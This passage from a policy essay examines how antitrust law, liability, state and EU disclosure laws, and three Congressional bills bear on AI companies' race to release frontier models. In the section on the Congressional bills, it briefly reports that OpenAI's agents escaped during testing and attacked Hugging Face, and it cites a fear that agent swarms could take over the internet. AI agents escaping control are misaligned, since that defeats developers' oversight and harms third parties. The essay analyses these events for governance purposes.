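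Amodei believes that good practices also spread through recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could work well for practices that employees like and that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research. It is less likely to persuade a company to give up two months of progress.

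Amodei acknowledges that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards by example when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off if even the most careful company's standards are far too low, especially since a company in second place can also set an example.

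### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If the two pizza shops agreed to stop promising fast delivery, their riders would be safer, but customers would wait longer and have nowhere else to go. An agreement among AI companies to improve their products more slowly raises the same problem. A company may slow down on its own, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with its rivals to do so.

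Companies that agree to limit competition for the sake of safety may still break US antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The corporate race argument is much the same claim applied to AI. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

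On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They seek to represent other paying subscribers, who they say will get less for their money if the products improve more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint uses no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The subscribers want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

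Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government to help the companies talk, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver, and a colleague said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

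The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Its weak point may be proving that the companies agreed to anything specific, since they endorsed a direction without setting a pace. The models they released in October and November also make it harder for subscribers to show that they lost anything, so the companies would face more legal risk if they actually slowed down together.

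#### The dispute over a waiver

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for such cooperation in draft defence legislation earlier in the year, before the September statements. No exemption was in force when the subscribers sued.

The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the requested exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation and for permission to agree among themselves to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push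 For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, though it too proposes a way to hold safety talks.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts it had consulted. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber quotes the experts without naming or counting them, so the result shows the range of opinion better than its balance:

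- Some thought that existing law was enough, and that an industry body could set safety standards within it.
- Others wanted companies to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan.
- One objected to weighing safety against competition at all, citing the engineers' case, and feared that regulators would go on to excuse cartels for other worthy purposes.
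- At least one thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

One expert pointed to the many industries that had restricted competition in the name of safety. But in 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to delay their introduction, and the companies settled. An antitrust exemption for AI would have to allow agreements to test models longer but not agreements to put off expensive safeguards.

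Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests. Sharing information about a dangerous flaw is easier to defend than agreeing on a release date. But in the formal models, firms race over when to release, so they would need to cooperate on release dates.

Congress could avoid the problem by requiring every developer to wait 60 days, because the companies would then not need an agreement. The subscribers say they do not object to companies asking for regulation.

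### Making developers pay for harm

Liability can give developers a reason to be careful even if no rule limits how fast they release models. Under ordinary negligence law, a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging, among other things, that it had cut short GPT-4o's safety testing to launch before Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. If courts accept such arguments, a company's rushed schedule could be used as evidence against it, and it could have to pay damages.

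A developer may be liable for harm even if its rivals were just as careless. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court found tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. This principle could help stop a race to the bottom, but only after someone has suffered harm and proved who caused it.

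The strongest limit on liability is that a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth 100 plans a release with a 1% chance of causing 10,000 in harm. The expected harm is 100, but the developer's expected loss is only 1. A precaution that costs 5 and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by 50 but the developer's expected loss by only 0.5. The developer would refuse it even if courts worked perfectly, so Choi and colleagues' ideal liability could not be achieved in such a case.

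Compulsory insurance could make developers pay before a disaster. American nuclear operators must buy insurance, and if an accident at one plant costs more than its policy covers, the other operators contribute to a common fund. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' precautions. But the law caps what the nuclear industry pays, and insurers would struggle to price an AI catastrophe that has never happened.

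Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. If it did, a company that had met the law's requirements would have little reason to do more.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from January 2027, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

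These laws make it harder for a developer to drop a precaution in secret, and they give rivals some evidence about one another, which can help in a stag hunt. They do much less to stop a developer from lowering its standards openly. Under SB 53, a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause.

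The penalties are also small. A violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, and OpenAI earned that much about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. In the 1970s, the maximum federal fine Ford faced was likewise far less than the cost of protecting the Pinto's fuel tank.

The EU's AI Act requires more than disclosure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's rate of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, 3% of annual revenue would be about $800 million, enough to influence a launch date. But the act leaves developers and regulators to define adequate protection, and a company can argue that its shorter tests are an improvement.

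### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. None was law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they require:

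| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

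The MONITOR Act would most directly affect early release. In the example based on Choi and colleagues' model, two firms released early, although each would have earned more if both had waited. Both would be better off if a regulator made them wait for a reliable test, so they would have reason to support such a rule. If the tests were unreliable, requiring approval would delay products without making them much safer.

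Requiring approval before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. The SAFE AI Act would deal better with such dangers because its evaluators would work where developers train and test models. Its liability rule seems stricter than ordinary negligence law, under which victims must usually show that a developer was careless.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, long after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared a swarm of agents could take over the internet. In September, President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. State laws may therefore remain important, and Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

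### Rules about who decides

The state laws and the three proposals in Congress concern model safety and the conduct of AI developers. According to Transformer's description, none of the federal proposals limits which decisions a bank or a shop may hand to an AI. All of these measures could succeed, and steps 4 to 9 of the corporate race argument could still hold. The measures might even speed up delegation, because firms would trust safer models with more decisions.

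In June 2026, Anthropic suggested investment accounts for citizens, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These measures would support people who lose work or income to AI, but they would not give anyone a reason to keep human reviewers or train new ones.

The EU has come closest to a general rule on delegating decisions to AI. Its AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The overseers must be able to overrule the system and must know about automation bias. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions about people if the effects are serious. But these rules are meant to protect the people affected by the decisions, so a company can still let AI choose its suppliers, set its prices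 and plan its investments.

The EU's oversight duties for AI used in hiring and credit were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Rules about the use of AI are also harder to pass than rules about frontier models, because they affect far more companies. When New York City's council considered a package of AI bills in October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the bills could cover routine software and customer service. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, asked the council to concentrate on clearly defined high-risk uses and questioned whether the city needed its own rules after the RAISE Act. That act regulates frontier developers, so it does not replace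 rules on what other businesses let AI decide. A regulator can specify how much of a decision a person must check if the decision already needs a licence, as prescribing does in Utah, but most business decisions do not need one.
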